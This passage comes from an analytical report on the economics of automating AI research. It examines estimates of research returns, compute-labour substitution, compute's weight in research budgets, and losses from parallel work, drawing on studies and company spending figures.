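| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but SAT solvers are the only field where the whole interval is above 1. The medians are fairly close to the results of simple division, as expected when the data consist of little more than two growth rates. If division is as misleading in these fields as it was in chess, the Bayesian estimates can't be used to detect it.

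The separate exponents look less believable than r. In all four fields, the median estimate of λ is above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually expect the speed to less than double. The data probably provide some information about the ratio of the exponents but very little about either one alone.

The estimates also depend heavily on which researchers the analysts count. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted people who had published papers that OpenAlex classified under both computer vision and deep learning. The figures in the table imply that this group grew by about 90% a year. The number of AI papers has grown by about 9% a year, and using that rate instead would raise r from 1.5 to about 11. Counting all AI papers is surely too broad, since most have nothing to do with image recognition. But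 the narrower count leaves out people whose work on other kinds of neural networks also improved computer vision.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of the three researchers behind these estimates, had studied the same question in a 2020 master's thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from What's New Under the Sun, describes how the thesis compared the number of authors in several areas of machine learning with progress on standard benchmarks, including 56 measures for computer vision. Research effort in computer vision rose about tenfold, but progress did not speed up. The results for language processing and machine learning on graphs were similar.

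This is compatible with an r above 1 for computer vision, because steady progress with a growing workforce shows only that φ is below 1. To calculate r, we also need the rate of progress. Computer chips, for example, also improved at a steady pace while research effort grew, and their r was about 5.

### Estimates for language models

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended the Bayesian method to language models and got a central estimate of 1.9, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate and lower ones for computer vision and reinforcement learning to argue that diminishing returns probably would not stop progress from accelerating after full automation.

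The language model estimate is the only one of the three whose interval lies entirely above 1. But the interval reflects only the uncertainty that the method allows for. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of authors in the field, and many people who build the leading models publish little. If the staff of AI companies grew faster than the number of authors, the estimate is too high.

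*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* measures research effort by company staff instead. It estimates that staff grew by 0.86 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.4-fold, and software efficiency by 0.92. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

This estimate mainly concerns inference efficiency, whereas most others concern training efficiency. Inference efficiency is the amount of useful work that a finished model can do with a given amount of compute. It matters more for automated research because it determines how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how similar r is for the two kinds of efficiency.

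The figure of 1.07 is also very sensitive to the rate of software progress. One of the four estimates the paper combines tracks how much less compute models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science. Using that estimate alone would raise r to about 1.4. Ho's best guess that software improves tenfold a year would give 2.7, while the 1.57-fold a year from Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han's small training experiments would give only 0.5. A better measure of software efficiency would therefore help more than better counts of staff.

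### How Forethought reaches its estimate

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from Erdil and colleagues' results and gives most weight to the r of 1.4 for computer vision. It also makes a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, by dividing their rate of improvement by the growth in researchers. For problems with large datasets, the typical algorithm improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Forethought advises treating this estimate with particular caution because its assumptions are questionable.

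Forethought then adjusts r upward twice. The computer vision data cover only training efficiency, but developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them better tools. Forethought thinks including these gains might raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities that efficiency measures miss could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. Forethought's overall best guess is an r of about 1 to 4.

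Both adjustments are judgements, and the first is larger than it may seem. Gains that multiply each other add up when we take logarithms, so improvements after training would double r only if they grew as fast as training efficiency. A one-time fivefold efficiency gain from a new technique would raise the level of software efficiency without raising r in the long run.

Forethought also roughly halves its estimate, to between 0.5 and 2, because all of the evidence comes from a period when compute was growing, and software might have improved more slowly on a fixed stock of chips. The range extends well below 1, so the conclusion depends on whether half is the right amount.

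### What happens when compute is left out

Dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of the workforce credits people with everything that extra experiment compute achieved. Suppose research effort follows the Cobb-Douglas function, with a weight of γ on compute and 1 − γ on labour. In the steady state, the simple ratio is then

g_A / g_L = r × [(1−γ) + γ g_K/g_L]

If staff and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the bracket equals 1 and the ratio gives the correct r. If compute grows faster, the ratio is too high.

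Suppose a company's research staff doubles every year, its experiment compute quadruples, and its software efficiency triples. If labour is the only input, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If labour instead has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, which would be reasonable if the company divided its research budget in those proportions, research effort grows by a factor of 2^0.55 × 4^0.45, or about 2.7 a year, and r falls to ln 3 / ln 2.7, or about 1.1.

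This r of 1.1 is the return to doubling staff and compute together. If the company doubles only its staff, research effort rises by a factor of 2^0.55, and the return is 0.55 × 1.1, or about 0.6. Doubling the staff would eventually make software 1.5 times as efficient, compared with three times under the labour-only estimate.

A labour-only estimate needs two corrections before it can show what more researchers would achieve on their own. The first accounts for compute's past contribution to progress, and the second for holding compute fixed in the future. Together, they reduce the estimate in this example by a factor of 2.6. Dividing Forethought's initial range of 1 to 4 by the same factor gives about 0.4 to 1.5, somewhat lower than Forethought's own adjusted range.

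The size of the corrections depends on the weight of compute. The table uses the same growth rates throughout:

| Weight of compute | Return to all research effort (r) | Return to labour alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The weight of 0.20 comes from *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, one of the few studies to include both inputs. The paper sets it to the share of income that American research organisations did not spend on staff in 2017. With only that weight and long-run data on labour and computing power, its model explains about 88% of the variation in the number of AI papers and 66% of the variation in image classification performance.

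Although compute has a weight of only a fifth in this model, the paper concludes that cheaper computing has been the main driver of AI progress. Computing power doubled about every two years, so even a weight of 0.20 is enough to double research output every ten years without any new researchers. Leaving out an input that grows this fast can therefore cause a large error, even if its weight is small.

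However, the paper doesn't estimate r. It relates each year's output to that year's inputs and has no term for ideas getting harder to find. The good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, since series that rise steadily for decades tend to correlate. A typical research organisation in 2017 spent a much smaller share of its budget on computers than a leading AI company does now, so a weight of 0.20 is probably too low for these companies.

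Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of about two thirds, based on OpenAI's spending. They estimated that each year from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency roughly tripled. These figures give an r of just under 1 for all research effort and about 0.3 for labour alone. The calculation is imperfect because OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere, but it shows that the evidence for an r well above 1 depends largely on treating labour as the only input.

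Compute can bias the estimates even if analysts include it in research effort. Chan and colleagues note that measured software efficiency rose partly because inventions such as the Transformer save more compute in larger training runs. Historical estimates of r may therefore be too high if compute grows slowly in the future.

But better software can make up for some of this, because it also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought gives the example of a researcher who can train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop rather than in a data centre. A fixed stock of chips would allow more important experiments every year, but only if those experiments can stay the same size instead of growing along with the largest models.

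### Problems with the data

Even after correcting for compute, estimates of r would rest on weak data about both research effort and software progress. Research effort is hard to count because ideas often move between fields. Computer vision researchers developed residual connections, shortcuts that let information skip layers of a neural network, and language models now rely on them. A count of language model researchers misses the people who made that advance, but adding all computer vision researchers would include many whose work never helped language models.

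Counting only company staff creates the same problem. Suppose staff at AI companies double every year and software efficiency triples, but half of the useful research comes from universities, where effort grows by only 9% a year. Total effort then grows by about 48% a year, and r rises from 1.6 to 2.8. Leaving out universities therefore understates r, whereas leaving out compute overstates it. However, Ho and Whitfill doubt that university research contributes as much as company research, because ideas tested on a small budget may not work in the largest models.

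The output data are no better, because for most fields analysts have only an average growth rate and have to assume that software improved at a constant pace. If progress was slowing, the field had not reached its steady state, and simple division would give too high an r. Researchers could check this only in chess, and correcting for an error as large as the one they found there would reduce the language model estimate from 1.9 to about 0.7.

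Progress may also have sped up. If a company's staff doubled every year while its software efficiency rose threefold a year before reasoning models and sixfold afterwards, dividing doublings of efficiency by doublings of staff would give an r of 1.6 for the first period and 2.6 for the second. The higher figure could reflect one very productive idea. Without data for several years on either side of the change, researchers can't distinguish a temporary boost from permanently higher returns.

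### Experiments could provide better data

Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical work on the same historical data will add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. They suggest measuring how much software progress comes from better training data, randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets, and testing whether improvements found in small models still help in large ones.

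Researchers have since begun to address two of these. Patel and Han's experiments found that better data saved more compute than better training recipes did, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most software progress may come from data. If so, studies that count paper authors may be counting the wrong people, since much data collection and cleaning never appears in a paper. Gundlach and colleagues compared methods at different scales, but only in networks so small that the results may not hold for the leading models.

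Neither experiment varied the number of researchers or their budgets, so neither provides an estimate of r. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu announced plans for randomised trials to measure how well researchers can replace compute. In such a trial, researchers of similar skill might spend several months on the same problem with different amounts of compute. Inside companies, the best researchers may systematically receive the biggest compute budgets, and random assignment would prevent this.

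A trial like this would show how compute affects the speed of research, but it would reveal little about how quickly ideas get harder to find (φ), because software efficiency would hardly change over a few months. Researchers could estimate φ by giving similar teams different starting points, such as training recipes from 2020 and 2025, and comparing how much each team improved on its recipe. The team with the older recipe would need to be unaware of later discoveries, which would be hard to arrange with experienced researchers.

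Few besides the leading AI companies can afford tests at the largest scale, but these companies could also improve the estimates without new experiments. Chan and colleagues call for data on how companies divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. Several years of these figures, together with a consistent measure of software efficiency, would give researchers the kind of detailed data series they have so far had only for chess.

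## Can researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

Most estimates of labour's contribution rely on the Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes that extra researchers can always make up for missing experiment compute. That may be too optimistic. Researchers who are short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones, but eventually someone has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. If companies quickly reach the limits of these methods, hiring ten times as many people without buying more chips would hardly speed up progress.

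### A more flexible function

Economists often use a function that leaves the ease of substitution open. They call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES:

E = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As before, E is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight of compute. The new parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, and any excess of either is wasted.

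Suppose a company's compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weights. The company then expands its labour tenfold without adding compute. If σ is 0.5, the exponents become −1, and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. If σ is 1, it rises to 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If σ is 2, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10^0.5)², or about 4.3.

| Labour multiplied by | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 2 |
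|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

The value of σ barely matters if the workforce doubles but matters a great deal if it grows a hundredfold. No company could achieve a hundredfold increase by hiring, but AI systems might provide one.

When σ is below 1, adding labour cannot raise research effort above a ceiling. With compute fixed at 1, this ceiling is γ^(−σ/(1−σ)). With equal weights, it is 2 for σ = 0.5, about 5 for σ = 0.7 and about 100 for σ = 0.87. Economists have found values across roughly this range for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated 0.7 for American manufacturing. But manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, and a small error in σ changes the ceiling greatly.

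The ceiling also depends on what is scarce today. If σ is 0.5 but compute currently has a weight of only 0.1, because the company has plenty of chips and too few people, the ceiling is 10 instead of 2.

### Estimating σ from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at leading AI companies from the way they divided their spending as prices changed. If a researcher costs w and a unit of compute costs p, the cheapest way to obtain a given amount of research effort satisfies

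ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

When compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, a company that follows this rule uses 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much, so compute takes up a larger share of its budget even though compute has become cheaper. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much, and compute's share of the budget falls. An analyst can estimate σ by plotting compute per researcher against relative prices on log scales and taking the slope.

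The data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from PitchBook. For wages, Whitfill and Wu used the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they took the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using and divided it by the number of calculations those chips perform. None of the companies published figures for experiment compute over time, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it always equalled a third of training compute, a ratio based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

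The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their compute per employee by proportionally more than its relative price fell. If σ is 2.58 and labour and compute have equal weights, ten times the labour would raise research effort 4.6-fold, and adding more labour could keep raising it without limit.

### Why the answer flips

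This calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, the same unit buys a smaller and smaller part of an experiment as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the inputs to research are labour and the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. That number is xK/T, where T is training compute and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest model is enough, x is 1,000. The equation becomes

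ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T + constant

In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so ten times the labour would add nothing without more experiments.

The same spending data can support both answers. Suppose that a company's staff and wages stay the same while the price of compute halves. The company makes its largest training run ten times as big and uses ten times as much compute for experiments. On the first view, compute per researcher rose tenfold when the price halved, which implies that σ is ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.3. On the second view, a full-scale experiment now costs five times as much, yet the company runs as many per researcher as before. Because it didn't economise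 on the input that became more expensive, σ is zero.

The choice between the two versions therefore matters much more than the statistical error in either. Whitfill and Wu think the first version has better data. But they note that if that version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

The second estimate also has a serious weakness. Experiment compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Once the regression includes training compute, it already contains everything that determines K, and prices can only help to explain headcount. The estimate of σ therefore depends on whether headcount moved with prices, not on whether companies ran more or fewer experiments. The assumed ratio also looks wrong. According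 to the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which leaves far more for experiments than a third of the compute used for training.

The method also gets the levels of research compute wrong. It implies that OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, but the company reportedly spent around $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. The regression uses only changes, so this kind of error would not bias σ if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

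Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Variation | σ, compute as input | σ, near-frontier experiments as input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate that uses different compute prices is an exception. Its σ of 0.89 implies that labour and compute are weak complements, although with a standard error of 0.10 it is also compatible with Cobb-Douglas. So even the finding that raw compute and labour are substitutes depends on how analysts price chips.

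Better software may also bias the first estimate upward. If a more efficient training method lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, each experiment costs half as much even if the chips' rent hasn't changed. Compute then became cheaper than the first estimate assumes, and correcting for this would lower σ towards 1. The method also assumes that companies can freely adjust staff and chips at the going price, which is doubtful for companies that were doubling in size and buying most of their chips from one supplier.

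### Would slower researchers matter?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued against a low ceiling by considering what would happen with less labour. In this thought experiment, a company has OpenAI's chips, but its employees think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. Greenblatt expects that it would make much slower progress, perhaps ten times slower. If so, a company whose employees were ten times faster and all as good as the best should make much faster progress, since it would be a strange coincidence if extra ability stopped helping at exactly the level today's researchers have reached.

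Suppose compute is fixed and research output follows a CES function with equal weights on labour and compute. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth makes research 5.5 times slower, while multiplying it by ten makes research only 1.8 times faster. Under Cobb-Douglas, where the elasticity is 1, the same changes make research 3.2 times slower and 3.2 times faster.

Greenblatt and Eli Lifland developed the idea in a 2025 thought experiment about "slow corporations". It compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute. The first has fewer and weaker researchers than a real laboratory and far less time. The second resembles a real laboratory. The third has a huge staff of excellent automated researchers who think much faster than people. Readers who expect the slow company to fall far behind the normal one should, by the same reasoning, expect the automated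 company to pull far ahead, unless they can explain why the normal company is a special case.

Greenblatt also argues from history. Between 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet set off the current boom in neural networks, and 2025, the compute available for experiments grew about 100-million-fold, while research labour grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs had been in balance in 2012, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that doubling a company's chips would raise research effort by less than a hundredth of one percent. Companies would also have spent a falling share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, but they have instead bought chips as fast as they can.

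These facts are strong evidence against the view that labour and raw compute are poor substitutes, but much weaker evidence against the view that labour and near-frontier experiments are. Training runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has changed far less than its compute, and may even have fallen. A company that needs a constant number of these experiments has to keep spending more.

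Defenders of a ceiling also answer the thought experiments by pointing out that researchers at real laboratories already ask for more compute than they get. The slow company's employees would not ask for more, because they couldn't write code fast enough to use the chips they had. On this view, the requests are evidence that today's laboratories are near the point where compute becomes the constraint, so placing them there is no longer an arbitrary assumption.

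That answer is only partly convincing. Slow researchers could still use extra chips by letting a program search through thousands of network designs, or by running every test at full scale instead of guessing from small ones. Companies also bid as eagerly for researchers as for chips. If both are worth paying for, more of either must be useful even without more of the other. This supports a σ well above zero for modest changes in labour, but it isn't evidence about the effect of a hundredfold increase.

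Much depends on x, the gain from learning from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, in which case it doesn't affect σ. But if more skilled researchers can better predict large-scale results from small tests, labour can in effect produce experiments, which makes a shortage of compute easier to overcome.

### What AI researchers expect

Researchers who run such experiments mostly think compute would limit their progress. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that every employee had been replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would make cognitive labour 900 times as abundant. Compute, in this scenario, would keep growing at its recent pace.

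Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One pointed out that researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Even so, the five guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. If we read these guesses as changes in research effort and give labour and compute equal weights, they imply a σ between about 0.5 and 0.93. The true value could be higher, since a workforce that large would surely lose some output to duplicated work.

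The researchers also described how more labour could get more out of the same chips. A company could monitor experiments carefully and stop failing ones early. It could also avoid experiments based on a confused question, which one researcher considered a large source of waste. Small experiments often take mainly the time needed to write the code, so faster programming would allow many more of them. One researcher described fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, as limited more by talent than by compute.

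They disagreed about the value of choosing experiments better. One thought that good researchers already do this well, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could improve. Another suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a workforce that picked those more often might gain a great deal.

The five interviewees came from the interviewers' own professional networks, so they are not a representative sample, and Forethought thinks their views best reflect those of researchers who expect rapid progress. They were also guessing about a situation that nobody has experienced. But they knew firsthand what takes time in a real project, information that the studies of company budgets lack.

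### How much weight does compute deserve?

For the smaller changes in labour that companies are making now, the weight γ matters more than σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimates γ from data on individual research projects. It covers 151 neural networks, published between 2012 and 2021, that recognise images or locate objects in them. For each network, it records the compute used and the improvement over the models other researchers used as a benchmark at the time.

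The measure of labour came from a separate neural network trained on about 49,000 machine learning papers. For each paper, the network condensed its authors' track records into a single number that predicted how often other researchers would cite the paper and how good a journal would publish it. This number explained far more of the variation in citations than the usual measures, such as an author's previous citations.

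With both tasks combined, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15–0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28–0.30%. Compute therefore made up about 35% of the combined weight of compute and human capital. Its share was around 30% for image recognition and over 40% for object detection. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that research with these weights would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering, where universities spend around 6% of their budgets on equipment and software.

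Their main estimates assume a Cobb-Douglas function, though they report their test of σ supports that choice. The weights are less certain than they look because the human capital score has no natural unit. A 1% higher score isn't the same as 1% more researchers, so a different scale could give labour a larger or smaller weight. The compute figures also cover only the published model, not the failed attempts before it, which use most experiment compute.

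Greenblatt arrived at a somewhat higher weight for compute by judgement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts from the assumption that if a company's employees all worked X times as fast and it also had X times the experiment compute, its research would go X times as fast. The two weights then have to add up to 1. Greenblatt gives labour 0.55 and compute 0.45:

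speed of software progress = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Both inputs are measured as multiples of their present level. If employees worked four times as fast with the same compute, software progress would be 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Greenblatt also considers weights of 0.7 and 0.3 plausible for labour, which would give 2.6 and 1.5. A later estimate of how much AI tools sped up Anthropic's progress in 2026 depends on these weights, so it is uncertain too.

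Labour in this formula means the speed at which existing employees work. Hiring four times as many people would help less than making existing employees four times faster, because the extra people would get in each other's way. Greenblatt limits the formula to changes of less than about thirtyfold, since substitution could become harder beyond that. Within this range, a σ slightly above or below 1 changes the result only modestly. With Greenblatt's weights, ten times the labour gives a speed-up of 3.0 if σ is 0.8, 3.5 if it is 1 and 4.0 if it is 1.25.

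### What the companies spend

Company budgets provide a way to check these weights, because Cunningham and colleagues showed that a company that divides its research spending sensibly gives each input a share equal to its weight. Epoch AI has compiled spending for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

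| Company and period | Research and development compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At least 59% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

The figure for Anthropic's staff is an upper limit because it includes other costs that Epoch AI couldn't separate out, and it comes from press reports of the company's projections. All three staff figures include people who don't do research, so compute's share of research spending could be higher than the table shows. But the compute figures include final training runs as well as experiments, which makes the share too high. We don't know how large these errors are, so the budgets suggest only that the weight is above Greenblatt's 0.45.

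Compute spending has since grown much faster than these figures might suggest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that it is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

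Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with the fourfold rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026, which was 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that $5.6 billion of this came in the second quarter. Quarterly spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the following quarter, but the increase may partly reverse because about half of that $10 billion went on short-term contracts.

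Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter was almost six times the $1.7 billion that Kabir reports for its employees. Much of that compute served customers. But even if every employee were a researcher, a compute weight of 0.45 would match the budget only if the company used about 14% of its compute for experiments. According to Epoch AI, model development took around 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, though that includes final training runs.

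The mismatch doesn't prove that Greenblatt's weight is too low. A company may want many more good researchers than it can find or absorb in a year, but it can sign a contract for more chips within weeks. If so, labour would contribute more to research than its share of the budget implies. The extraordinary pay AI companies offer suggests they are short of researchers as well as compute.

Both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates are also consistent with compute spending growing faster than staff. If compute is a good substitute for people, companies are buying more of it because each calculation is getting cheaper, and a company that couldn't get more chips could largely compensate by hiring. If researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, companies are buying more compute because each useful experiment is getting more expensive, and new researchers at a company that couldn't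 get more chips would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run.

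## How much is lost when research is split among more people?

A company with ten times as many researchers would be unlikely to progress ten times as fast, even if it had enough chips for all of them. Some would repeat each other's work, and others would have to wait for colleagues' results. The parallelisation penalty, λ, combines all such losses in one exponent. Economists and AI forecasters have used values from about 0.2 to 1, which imply very different gains from a large expansion.

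### Where the effort goes

Doubling the inputs to research may not double its useful output, whereas a manufacturer that doubles its factories, workers and materials can at least make twice as many of the same goods. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of the result is mostly worthless.

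Duplication grows as more teams work without coordinating. Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas, and each team picks one at random without knowing what the others are doing. Ten teams will try between nine and ten different ideas on average, a hundred teams will try about 63, and a thousand will try practically all of them. The first tenfold increase in teams multiplies the number of ideas tried by 6.6, but the second by only 1.6.

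Real teams talk to each other, which reduces duplication, but they also tend to work on the same fashionable ideas. Rival companies keep their best results secret, so they often have to make the same discovery separately. Some of this repetition is useful because results from neural network experiments are noisy, and a second team may catch the first one's mistake.

Coordination takes up more time as a group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. Companies deal with this by dividing people into teams with managers, but then information travels more slowly, and someone has to fit the teams' work together at the end.

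Some steps also have to happen in order. A researcher can't design the next experiment until the last one has finished, however many colleagues are free to help. Computer scientists describe this limit with Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a project has to happen in sequence and n people share the rest perfectly, the project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1−s)/n)

With s = 0.2, ten people finish the project 3.6 times as fast as one person, a hundred finish it 4.8 times as fast, and no number of people can finish it more than five times as fast.

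Finally, a company that grows quickly may have to hire weaker candidates. This lowers output per researcher even if the researchers don't hinder each other, and analysts don't always separate this loss from the others.

### What different values of λ imply

The idea production function summarises these effects by making the speed of progress proportional to the size of the workforce raised to the power λ. The table excludes compute and shows the immediate effect of an expansion, before ideas become harder to find.

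| λ | Speed of progress with 2 times the staff | With 10 times | With 100 times | Staff needed for 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 316 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 5 times | 25 times | 27 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times | 10 times |

When the workforce grows tenfold, the average researcher contributes half as much as before if λ is 0.7 and a quarter as much if λ is 0.4. The difference between these values matters much less for a company that only doubles its staff.

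### Estimates from economics and from AI forecasters

The lowest value in the table comes from *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a meta-analysis of published estimates from research on economic growth. The estimates averaged about 0.2, which implies very heavy losses.

That figure probably exaggerates the losses in AI research. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that measured research resources by labour, as we would expect if rising salaries make spending a poor measure of effort. They also found higher values in studies that used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating cause from correlation. This method can correct for errors in measuring research effort, which tend to push ordinary estimates towards zero. They found some evidence of publication bias, so the published estimates may not be representative.

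A low λ doesn't necessarily mean low returns in the long run, because r also depends on φ. If λ is 0.2 and φ is 0.8, r is 1, and software efficiency still doubles for every doubling of research effort, though the full gain takes much longer to arrive.

AI forecasters mostly choose λ by judgement, since they can't reliably separate it from φ using historical data on software. Tom Davidson used 0.7 in a model of how quickly AI might transform the economy. He has defended a fairly mild penalty partly because rising salaries make the losses look larger than they are. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts the automation of AI research, uses about 0.5 for programmers working in parallel. In the debate over slow corporations, Greenblatt used 0.4, about the harshest of the proposed penalties, and believed the figure came from studies of software engineering.

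These values are closer together than they seem, because forecasters include different losses in them. Greenblatt once estimated that the number of people working on language models was tripling each year, but that average quality was falling, so the growth was equivalent to a doubling. Greenblatt applied Davidson's λ of 0.7 to this doubling, which left labour only 1.6 times as productive as the year before. An analyst who ignored quality and compared this 1.6-fold gain with the tripling in headcount would get an exponent of about 0.44, even though the exponent for working in parallel was 0.7.

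The distinction matters for AI systems because the thousandth copy of a model is as capable as the first. If much of the loss among people occurs because added researchers are less capable, a λ estimated from human headcounts is too low for AI researchers.

### More researchers or faster researchers

Making researchers ten times faster helps more than hiring ten times as many. If everyone worked ten times as fast, and their experiments also ran ten times as fast, a decade of research would fit into a year, whatever the value of λ. They would make the same discoveries in the same order, with no more duplication than before.

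Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, distinguishes between serial and parallel uplift. A serial uplift of 10 means that AI tools are as useful as having every researcher do everything ten times as fast, while a parallel uplift of 10 means that they are as useful as having ten times as many researchers. Raising parallel uplift to the power λ converts it into serial uplift. In the AI Futures Model, λ is about 0.5, so tools equivalent to having four times as many researchers are equivalent to only doubling every researcher's speed.

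People who compare AI assistance with hiring need to know whether an estimate of uplift describes faster researchers or the equivalent of more researchers. If tools double researchers' speed, a company would need 2.7 times as many researchers to get the same benefit by hiring when λ is 0.7, and 5.7 times as many when λ is 0.4. The basic idea production function does not capture this difference because it treats faster researchers as extra researchers.

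Speeding up researchers still helps more than adding researchers when experiments don't get any faster. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, software improves 3.5 times as fast if researchers work ten times as fast. With ten times as many researchers, it improves only 2.4 times as fast if λ is 0.7, and 1.7 times as fast if λ is 0.4.

Actual AI tools fall somewhere between the two cases. A programmer who gets a working function in one minute instead of ten is faster at that task. But a programmer who sets ten AI agents to work on ten parts of a project is closer to running a small team, and faces the same problems of duplicating work and fitting the parts together.

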